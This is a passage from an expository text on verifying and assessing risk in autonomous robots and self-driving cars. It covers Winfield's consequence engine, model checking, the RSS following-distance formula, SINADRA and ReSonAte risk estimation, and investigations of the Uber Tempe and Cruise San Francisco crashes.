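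In one run Winfield describes, A could easily have reached one of the two robots but wavered between them until both had fallen in. The engine starts afresh every half second without storing its last choice, and because the two robots were in equal danger, nothing made it favour the same one each time. A's successes were largely luck. The robots never started from exactly the same places at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A went to save it. If there was still time afterwards, A saved the other too.

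Having no memory also has an advantage. Real robots do not travel in perfectly straight lines, and starting afresh lets the engine correct its predictions as A gets closer to H. The predictions in the third trial were right, since both robots were heading for the hole, and the error lay in how A chose its action from them. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two robots, but decided against it because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That seems right for a rule about whose life comes first. But a rule that made A stay with whichever robot it had set off to save would probably have stopped most of the wavering without ranking the two, so part of the problem looks like ordinary engineering.

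### Checking the decision-maker

*Model checking* explores every state that a program can reach to find out whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails in any state, the model checker returns the steps that led there as a counterexample. Theorem proving, which researchers used on ACAS X, derives a result from formulas instead of going through the cases.

A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so nobody can model-check a robot and its surroundings in full detail. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) proposed checking only the part that makes the high-level decisions, written as a *rational agent*, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and rules. A belief is a stored statement, such as "the human is in danger", and it may be false. Decisions at this level usually depend on things like whether a sensor reading has passed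 a threshold rather than on its exact value, which keeps the number of cases finite.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied this method to the consequence engine. They rewrote the engine as an agent program with two filters. The first keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, and the second keeps those among them with the lowest severity for the robot. When the human is walking safely past the hole, the second filter removes "ahead", which closes the gap in the original rule. A separate routine then picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

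Dennis and colleagues first checked the program in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that no human ever fell in, because in some states the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove, for each human, the narrower property that if the robot believes she is in danger and that there is a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in.

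A second tool, which calculates probabilities, found that the first human never fell into the hole and that the second fell in with a probability of about 0.72. These numbers differ greatly from the results with real robots, and they reflect the grid more than the engine. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human.

Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They replaced the simulator with a stand-in that offered four abstract actions, $a_1$ to $a_4$. For each action, it could report any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible reports for each action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ for all four. The model checker explored every combination.

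One property they proved says that if the engine selects an action that it believes will put the human in the hole, then it believes that every other action would put her there too. With $B$ for "the engine believes" and $\Box$ for "always", this is

$$\Box\Big(B(\text{selected}(a_1)) \land B(\text{hole}(a_1)) \;\rightarrow\; B(\text{hole}(a_2)) \land B(\text{hole}(a_3)) \land B(\text{hole}(a_4))\Big)$$

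where $\text{hole}(a)$ means that action $a$ ends with the human in the hole, $\land$ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

Suppose a programmer had made the engine add the human's and robot's scores together. In one of the 65,536 combinations, the human falls in under $a_1$ while the robot stays safe, for a total of 10. Under $a_2$, the human has a collision and the robot falls in, for a total of 14. Under $a_3$ and $a_4$, both fall in, for a total of 20. This engine would select $a_1$ even though $a_2$ keeps the human out of the hole, and the model checker would report this combination as a counterexample. A tester trying a few dozen plausible scenes could easily miss it.

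### Correct choices from wrong beliefs

The letter $B$ in the formula limits what the proof covers. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that their method replaces the claim that nothing bad ever happens, $\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$, with the claim that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens, $\Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad}$. The second claim can be true even when something bad happens.

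Suppose the simulator predicts that the human will pass a metre to the side of the hole, when she is about to step into it. Since no simulated action puts her in the hole, the engine chooses the action that is best for the robot. She falls in, but the property still holds, because the engine never selected an action that the simulator predicted would harm her. The car in the earlier example, which drove past the parked van because it had the wrong probability for a hidden child, would also have passed this kind of check.

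Fisher and colleagues defend checking only the robot's choices. They argue that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. People judge one another similarly, and regard someone as acting safely if they take in the available information and competently make the safest choice. The method also distinguishes a robot that knowingly chose a dangerous action from one whose model of its surroundings was too weak. This is useful after an accident because the two faults need different repairs. However, the method doesn't establish before deployment how often the robot's beliefs will be wrong, and wrong beliefs could easily account for most of the risk.

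The proof does not show that the rules are sound, either. The engine puts every human outcome ahead of every robot outcome, so it would send the robot into the hole to spare a human a low-speed bump. The model checker confirms that the engine follows this priority. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions, such as letting a robot move too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. The engine also rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, and it looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless action will leave the robot with only harmful ones.

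The verified program also differed from the one that ran on the robots. The original engine was written in Python and ranked actions by weighted sums. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that verifying it involved converting this scoring into logical reasoning about how severe an outcome was and who suffered it. The proof therefore applies to the converted version.

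Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap with a later design, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Their simulator still produces numbers, such as the human's distance from danger, but a separate module compares the actions using explicit rules. Combining the numbers into one score would have made model checking difficult, because arbitrary numerical values can create an infinite or very large number of states. The team wrote the module in Python, the language of the robot's software, and built a translator that turns the same code into a model for checking. They also replaced the grid of 30 points with a planner. If every action the controller proposes would let the human get too close to danger, the planner suggests three points where the robot could intercept her, and the engine simulates those.

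Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's three laws as test rules, while accepting that they have obvious shortcomings, and verified that the robot's decision module follows them. They say nobody can show that such a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that it acts for the right reasons. Their simulator assumes that a human walks in a straight line towards some object and does not know which objects are dangerous. A person who stops to answer her phone breaks the first assumption, and checking the decision module would not reveal this error in the simulation.

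Checking the beliefs themselves is still an open problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), which Dennis and Fisher co-wrote, says it is unclear how to verify that a system's internal picture of its surroundings is correct. It also calls for methods that detect when a model no longer fits what it represents.

### How a small change makes the robot hostile

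Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easy it is to turn a robot of this kind against the person it is meant to help. They used two 60 cm tall humanoid robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which was which. The other had this information and evaluated five actions about once a second: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It inferred the human's goal from the direction she was moving and assumed that she would go wherever it pointed.

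The robot scored each predicted outcome by how far the human, or the robot itself, would end up from the wrong button. With $d$ as that distance in metres, the score is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

which is about 0.08 on the wrong button and almost 1 at a distance of a metre. The three versions of the robot differed in a single line of code, which determined whose score counted.

| Version | Score it maximises | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
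|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's | does nothing | points to the right button, and she switches |
| Competitive | its own | goes to the right button and blocks her | goes to the right button and ignores her |
| Aggressive | minus the human's | points to the wrong button, and she switches | does nothing |

Suppose the human is heading for the wrong button and the buttons are at least a metre apart. Doing nothing scores 0.08 and pointing to the correct button scores almost 1, so the ethical robot points. If the scores are negated, doing nothing scores −0.08 and pointing scores almost −1, so the robot lets her make the mistake. The robot predicts the consequences equally accurately in both cases. A model checker could detect such a change to the rules, but only if somebody ran it again on the altered code.

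In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots. They considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse would take regulation and law. In the published version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), they argued that even with strong governance, the danger of somebody tampering with the rules raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

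Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe three ways in which this could happen. A manufacturer might hide behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. Owners or support engineers might choose bad settings if the rules are adjustable, so Vanderelst and Winfield recommend fixing the rules in the code. They treat hackers changing the rules in a whole fleet of cars as the most serious risk. Any driverless car can be hacked, but they argue that explicit ethics make an attack easier because a small number of rules govern the robot's behaviour. Having a few explicit rules in one place also makes the decision-maker practical to verify.

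Their argument supports protecting the rules more than it supports leaving them out. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, whether or not anyone calls its rules ethical, so it would already have most of what an attacker needs. The question has not yet come up in practice. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that he expected none for some years.

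## Risk assessment inside automated vehicles

A car has to leave enough room to stop if the one in front brakes without warning. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets that distance with a fixed formula, regardless of how likely the other driver is to brake. Other systems estimate how dangerous the present situation is and adjust the car's behaviour accordingly. This can remove a lot of unnecessary caution, but safety then depends partly on how accurate the estimate is.

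### A fixed rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because they doubted that test driving could ever show a self-driving car to be safe enough. Their target was one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to restart after every change to the planning software.

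No car can be guaranteed to stay out of accidents, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop the others from driving into it. RSS is therefore designed so that a car never causes an accident. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given you, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

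For the first rule, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- $\rho$: the rear car's response time
- $a$: the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- $b_{\min}$: the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards
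- $b_{\max}$: the hardest braking it expects from the front car

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 m before it starts braking, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' total distances, about 43 m. If $b_{\min}$ falls to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 62 m.

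The proof that this distance is enough considers one dangerous episode at a time. While the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, the car may drive freely. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees no collision during the episode. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to the next episode. When several other cars are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

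Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this argument with theorem-proving software. They also proved that the distance is the smallest possible, because at any shorter distance some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. They did the same for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. They left sideways movement unresolved because the proofs rely on a car stopping before it reverses direction, and a car can drift left and then right without stopping.

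They also used the proof to derive a monitor that compares a car's behaviour with the model. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough for the RSS response to have prevented the collision that followed.

The guarantee assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ and never reverses, that the rear car can always brake at $b_{\min}$, and that the measured speeds and distances are right. More cautious assumptions make the car less useful. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which requires a gap of 68 m in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

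### Why a fixed distance is sometimes wrong

A single set of constants for all weather can combine conditions that rarely occur together. On a wet road, $b_{\min}$ might fall to 3 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ to 6 m/s², giving a safe distance of 54 m. An engineer who needs one set for all weather has to pair the rear car's braking on a wet road with the front car's braking on a dry one. This gives 62 m, which is 8 m more than the wet road requires and 19 m more than the dry one does.

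Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different RSS parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. The Fraunhofer researchers who developed dynamic risk management want the car to adjust these values continuously to its situation. Schneider and colleagues point out that human drivers break the RSS rules quite often. A car that always followed them might therefore be overly cautious, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

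A fixed rule can also allow too little distance. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car following another at the RSS distance on a motorway where a broken-down truck is blocking the lane. The front car swerves round the truck at the last moment instead of braking, and the rear car suddenly has the stationary truck in front of it.

With the numbers above, and allowing for the length of the front car, the truck would be a little under 50 m away. Braking at 4 m/s², the car would need 60 m to stop, even if it didn't accelerate while responding. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need 35 m, so on a dry road it could probably still stop in time, but the formula for following a moving car doesn't guarantee this. The RSS rule about poor visibility might cover hidden trucks. Wolf would reply that engineers can't make a car safe just by adding cases, because their list will never be complete.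 A human driver who noticed brake lights in the next lane would have dropped back before the truck came into view.

### SINADRA: predicting what other drivers are about to do

Jan Reich and Mario Trapp introduced SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) in *SINADRA* (2020) to help automated vehicles anticipate some changes in road users' behaviour. Many risk metrics use only positions and speeds, so they respond to a change in behaviour after it has begun. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021) explains that SINADRA adds knowledge about the surroundings. SINADRA takes into account the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users, which an earlier Fraunhofer method had deliberately left out so that it would work anywhere.

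It uses a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities, which depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others.

An example network with invented numbers has three variables: whether a queue of stationary traffic is out of sight ahead, whether brake lights are visible in the next lane, and whether the car in front will brake hard in the next few seconds. Arrows lead from the first variable to the other two.

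- There is a queue with probability 0.1.
- Brake lights are visible with probability 0.8 if there is a queue and 0.1 if there isn't.
- The car in front brakes hard with probability 0.3 if there is a queue and 0.01 if there isn't.

If the car sees brake lights, the probability of a queue is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

and the probability of hard braking is 0.47 × 0.3 + 0.53 × 0.01, or about 0.15. If it sees none, the same calculation gives 0.024 for a queue and 0.017 for hard braking. The car in front is doing the same speed in both cases, so a metric based on its motion would give the same answer.

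At each step, SINADRA observes the relevant features of the situation, uses the network to predict how the situation may develop, and assigns a risk class to each possible behaviour of the car. The class determines a parameter of the ordinary driving function. For example, following at 35 m might count as high risk if the probability of hard braking is above 10%, and the parameter might be $b_{\max}$ in the RSS formula.

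| | No brake lights | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a queue | 2.4% | 47% |
| Probability that the car in front brakes hard | 1.7% | 15% |
| Risk class of following at 35 m | low | high |
| Value used for $b_{\max}$ | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Required distance at 20 m/s | 35 m | 43 m |

When there are no brake lights, the car gains 8 m, but the proof no longer covers a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car does brake that hard, the rear car has to brake harder than the 4 m/s² the formula assumes, which it probably can on a dry road. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², a gap of 14 m would be enough.

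As with the parked van, one wrong probability can change the decision. If the designers had estimated the probability of a queue at 0.01 by counting queues on quiet rural roads, the car would calculate a 3.2% chance of hard braking from the same brake lights and stay at 35 m.

The 2021 software paper demonstrates SINADRA in CARLA, an open driving simulator, in a scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes. Schneider and colleagues call the implementation a proof of concept and mention a later application to a distributed logistics system. The demonstration shows that the software can assign a risk class based on features of a scene while the car is driving. Showing that the classes are right would require comparing them with how often accidents follow.

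### ReSonAte: checking whether the car's defences still work

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison for a different method, *ReSonAte*. SINADRA predicts what other road users will do, while ReSonAte estimates how well the car's own protections are currently working.

It starts from a *bow-tie diagram*, which safety engineers have long used to show how ordinary events can turn into accidents. Threats are on the left, consequences are on the right, and all the paths between them pass through one central event, the moment when control is lost. Barriers along the paths may stop an event from leading to the next. In the diagram for a simulated self-driving car:

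- The threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path.
- The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car, which should slow down in time.
- The central event is that the car is approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed.
- The second barrier is automatic emergency braking, which relies on radar.
- The consequence is a collision.

Engineers usually draw such a diagram once, at design time. ReSonAte makes the probability that each barrier will work depend on the current weather, known faults and the output of monitors running in the car. If the two threats occur $r_1$ and $r_2$ times a minute, the driving network handles them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and emergency braking works with probability $p_3$, the expected number of collisions per minute is

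$$\lambda = \big[r_1(1-p_1) + r_2(1-p_2)\big](1-p_3)$$

This is the *hazard rate*. The probability of at least one collision within $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian crosses every two minutes and another vehicle gets in the way once a minute. In clear weather, the network handles 90% of these threats and emergency braking catches 80% of the rest. The hazard rate is then 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 per minute, or a 3% chance of a collision in the next minute. If the cameras blur and rain degrades the radar, the network might handle only 60% of the threats and emergency braking might catch only 50% of the rest. With the same traffic, the hazard rate rises to 0.3 per minute and the chance of a collision to 26%.

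### Where the barrier probabilities came from

Hartsell and colleagues used simulations to measure how well the barriers worked. To test how well the driving network avoided other vehicles, they ran 300 scenes in which another vehicle got in the way exactly once, and recorded how often the car lost control of the situation. Seven signals affected the result. Six were yes-or-no outputs from detectors that check each of the three cameras for blur and blockage. The seventh came from a monitor that measures how much the current view differs from the 6,000 images it was trained on. It could detect unusually bright scenes, for instance.

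Six yes-or-no signals have 64 combinations, so 300 scenes would provide fewer than five for each. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each signal separately and combined the results, assuming that the signals were independent. For the yes-or-no signals, they used Laplace's rule of succession. If the car lost control in $k$ of $n$ scenes, the barrier's estimated probability of success is

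$$1 - \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With no failures in 50 scenes, the estimated success rate is 98%, so the car never treats a barrier as perfect after a short run of successes. The same function covers both pedestrians and vehicles because the network seemed about equally good at avoiding them.

The diagram's formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently under the current conditions. This assumption can hold even when rain affects both barriers, as long as the calculation includes rain, but a shared cause that the calculation leaves out, perhaps a failing power supply, makes the estimate too low. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, independence implies that they fail together 1% of the time. If half of the first barrier's failures come from a cause that also disables the second, they fail together at least 5% of the time.

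*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes another dependence, between how well a car tracks vehicles and how badly a collision injures people. Treating the two as independent understates the risk. The framework recommends Bayesian networks because they can represent such links, whereas a bow-tie diagram like ReSonAte's allows only straight chains that meet in the middle. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, likewise propose causal networks for systems whose world model depends on machine learning.

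SINADRA's networks can be built from expert knowledge or from data, and Fraunhofer has developed a method for training them. *LADRI* (2024) describes an indicator that learns to predict risk directly from driving data. Learning from data saves experts from filling in probability tables, but it makes it harder to identify which number was wrong after a bad decision.

### How well the estimates matched

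Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte's collision-rate estimates in CARLA on 46 scenes with varying cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened, blurred or partly blocked the camera images. Across 608 simulated runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. The estimated rates rose and fell with the observed ones, especially when the researchers grouped similar runs. ReSonAte's estimates tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision per minute.

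A numerical comparison measured how probable the observed collisions were under ReSonAte's changing estimates and under a constant rate of 0.829. The natural logarithm of this probability was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate. The difference of 30.9 is reported as a likelihood ratio, but it is a difference of logarithms, and the actual ratio is about 26 trillion. That ratio accumulated over 608 runs. For a single run, the observed result was on average only about 5% more probable under ReSonAte's estimate. The changing estimate was clearly better than the constant one, but the outcome of any particular drive was still largely a matter of chance.

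The constant rate had an advantage in this test because the researchers calculated it from the same collisions it was tested on. But the barrier probabilities and the test results came from the same simulator, and the paper suggests that a few of the 46 scenes had also helped to produce the probabilities. The test did not measure how well the estimates would transfer to real roads.

The collision rate in the test was also far above any acceptable rate, at 0.829 collisions per minute, or about 50 an hour. The experiment shows that ReSonAte can distinguish bad conditions from worse ones for a car that crashes this often. It provides almost no evidence about whether the method could distinguish one collision in 100,000 hours from one in a million hours, which is closer to what a manufacturer would need to know. Hartsell and colleagues recognise that random simulation rarely produces the combinations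 of faults and weather that cause accidents in a mature system, and they propose to search for these combinations deliberately in future work.

The calculation itself takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower. On a desktop computer with four graphics processors, the driving network alone took 0.024 seconds per cycle, and adding the monitors raised this to 0.217 seconds. A car moving at 20 m/s travels almost 4 m in the additional 0.193 seconds, and this delay would use up a large part of the half-second response time in the RSS example.

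The researchers also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated chance of hitting an obstacle rose to 25%. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters, the estimate fell to 15%. The researchers had not yet checked these estimates against a large number of runs.

ReSonAte estimates the risk of continuing in present conditions. It does not compare possible actions or predict how conditions will change, so it covers less of the loop than the early grid-world planner did. It is meant to trigger a fallback, such as stopping the car or bringing the underwater vehicle to the surface, when the hazard rate exceeds the limit for a given severity.

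### A simpler layer underneath

Safety standards grade components by *safety integrity*, which determines how rigorously engineers have to guard against hardware and software faults. The methods for doing this work very well for conventional software. Schneider and colleagues concede that parts of dynamic risk management may lack safety integrity, because they have to do more than carry out a specified function correctly. The risk assessment also has to help determine what counts as safe behaviour, and it may use AI models to do so. Researchers don't yet know whether equally effective safeguards exist for such models.

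This is why they keep a conventionally engineered last layer of defence, although the layers above it should ideally be good enough that it rarely has to act. They are more confident about the part that assesses the car's own capabilities, because engineers can write it as simple logical conditions and build it to a high grade.

How much such a system gains depends on the minimum distance the last layer enforces. If that layer enforces the full 43 m, the risk assessment can only make the car more cautious. If it enforces only 14 m, the risk assessment can choose any distance above that, and a mistake leads to hard braking instead of a crash, as long as the car can brake as hard as the one in front. Most of the benefit of assessing risk on board comes from being able to choose distances between 14 m and 43 m. Engineers still have to prove, without relying on the assessment, that the lower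 limit is safe.

A last layer also protects less if it relies on the same local model as the layers above it, as the parked-van example showed. In the Fraunhofer design, one perception system supplies both the ordinary driving function and the risk assessment. A person who has just stepped into view is particularly hard to assess because the car has had little time to measure which way they are going.

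Schneider and colleagues suggest having the car estimate how likely its perception is to be wrong, so that the risk assessment can account for it. In practice, these estimates are often so high that the car would react too frequently. One remedy is to combine estimates from several moments, but the car may not have time to do this.

The risk model can also have gaps. Gleirscher (2019) notes in *Risk Structures* that engineers can usually label only some of a machine's possible states as safe or dangerous, leaving the rest unclassified. They can treat the unclassified states as allowed until somebody finds a danger in them, or as forbidden until somebody shows that they are safe. Gleirscher builds his method on the first approach because the second, which starts with every state unsafe, can be too restrictive. The last layer could reasonably follow the second approach even if the risk assessment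 above it follows the first.

### Off-road machines

Stopping, often the simplest last resort for a car, can be the wrong choice for an off-road vehicle. Wolf describes one climbing a slope when its sensors detect an obstacle hidden by the terrain. It brakes, loses traction and starts to slide, and may roll over. An expert driver might hit the obstacle and stop safely later, where the ground allows it. A rule that treats collision as the only harm can't lead to that choice. If the designers rated the harm of a rollover at 100 and of hitting the obstacle at 10, and braking had a 20% chance of causing a rollover, the expected harm would be 20 for braking and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

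Off-road surroundings are also harder to describe in advance. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* describes current methods for defining an operational design domain as too immature for these surroundings. It recommends using six layers originally devised for road traffic: the ground itself, fixed infrastructure, temporary changes such as a fallen tree, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as maps. Engineers can then add difficulty one layer at a time, so they are less likely to overlook something.

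The whitepaper recommends using SINADRA to adjust a machine's safety settings, for example in response to the risk from nearby pedestrians. It also requires engineers to prove that any change to those settings is safe. This is stricter than letting a network choose the settings freely, and would probably mean approving a range of values beforehand.

Fraunhofer IESE also proposes a check on the machine's perception. The machine predicts what it should detect next and compares the prediction with its sensor data. A mismatch, such as a person who suddenly disappears from the data, suggests that perception has become unreliable. If the mismatch is large and persists, the machine should switch to the manoeuvre with the least risk. This partly checks the beliefs that the verification of Winfield's robots assumed to be true. It won't reveal an error that affects the prediction and the sensor data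 in the same way, such as a hole missing from both the map and the camera image.

### Driving models that reason in words

Some recent research models for driving, such as Waymo's EMMA (2024) and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), can plan a path and also describe the scene and explain a driving decision in text. One might write that it is slowing down because a ball has rolled into the road and a child may follow. A Bayesian network can draw that conclusion only if someone has included a variable that represents the ball.

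The model's written explanation is easier for people to read than a table of probabilities, but harder to use as a safety check. "A child may follow" could mean a chance of one in five or one in a thousand, so it can't be compared with a numerical threshold. The explanation may also have little to do with the path the model chooses. Testers can check this by removing the ball from the scene, or the sentence about the child from the text, and seeing whether the car still slows down. Even if the car no longer slows down, the result covers only that scene, and nobody can list all the others in advance.

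RSS does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can add the same distance check to a model of this kind. The check would stop the car from following another vehicle too closely, however convincing the model's written justification. But the following-distance formula would not catch a model that described the ball correctly and drove on at full speed, because there is nothing in the road to keep a distance from until the child appears.

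## Two crashes in which a self-driving car misread the scene

Two well-investigated crashes show what can happen when a car acts on a wrong model of its surroundings. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking across the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had just struck, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. In both crashes, the car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her.

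### Tempe: a pedestrian with no predicted path

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with a safety driver at the wheel. A pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which includes a log of how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

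| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
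| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the software treated the woman crossing the road as stationary. If the label lasted until the next observation, the software applied the usual goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal is to continue along the lane, so the software still did not predict that she would cross.

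Labeling her a pedestrian would not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement only if it had kept the same label on her for long enough.

The car could have predicted the collision from the positions its software discarded, using the same assumption as Winfield's small robots, that people keep walking in a straight line. By the NTSB's measurements, the pedestrian walked roughly 3 m between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, or about 1.75 m/s. Continuing in that line at that speed would put her at the edge of the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first recorded her there, and in front of the car at impact. At 3.9 seconds the car was still 74 m away and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop.

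### A second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, unless the driver took over sooner. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

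After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when its software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately, with the same limit on how fast the braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Most of the opportunity to avoid the crash had passed before the software recognised an emergency.

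The safety driver was supposed to handle emergencies, but the car gave her no signal when the one-second delay began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

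People are bad at watching for failures in automated systems, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second person in each car.

Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

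Arizona suspended Uber's testing after the crash. When Uber resumed in Pittsburgh nine months later, it limited the cars to 25 mph and put two people in each. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the earlier delay, even when braking could only make the collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments, and that Arizona require a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers before issuing a testing permit.

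### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the San Francisco crash and released a partly redacted version of Exponent's review (Cruise, 2024). On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody in it and a Nissan to its left set off when the traffic light turned green. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her forward and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

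Up to that point, the Cruise car had tracked her for more than half a minute and labelled her correctly. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path, so it didn't respond to the danger in the next lane.

After the Nissan hit her, the self-driving car tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before it hit her, because it detected something in the space ahead, and had time to slow only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

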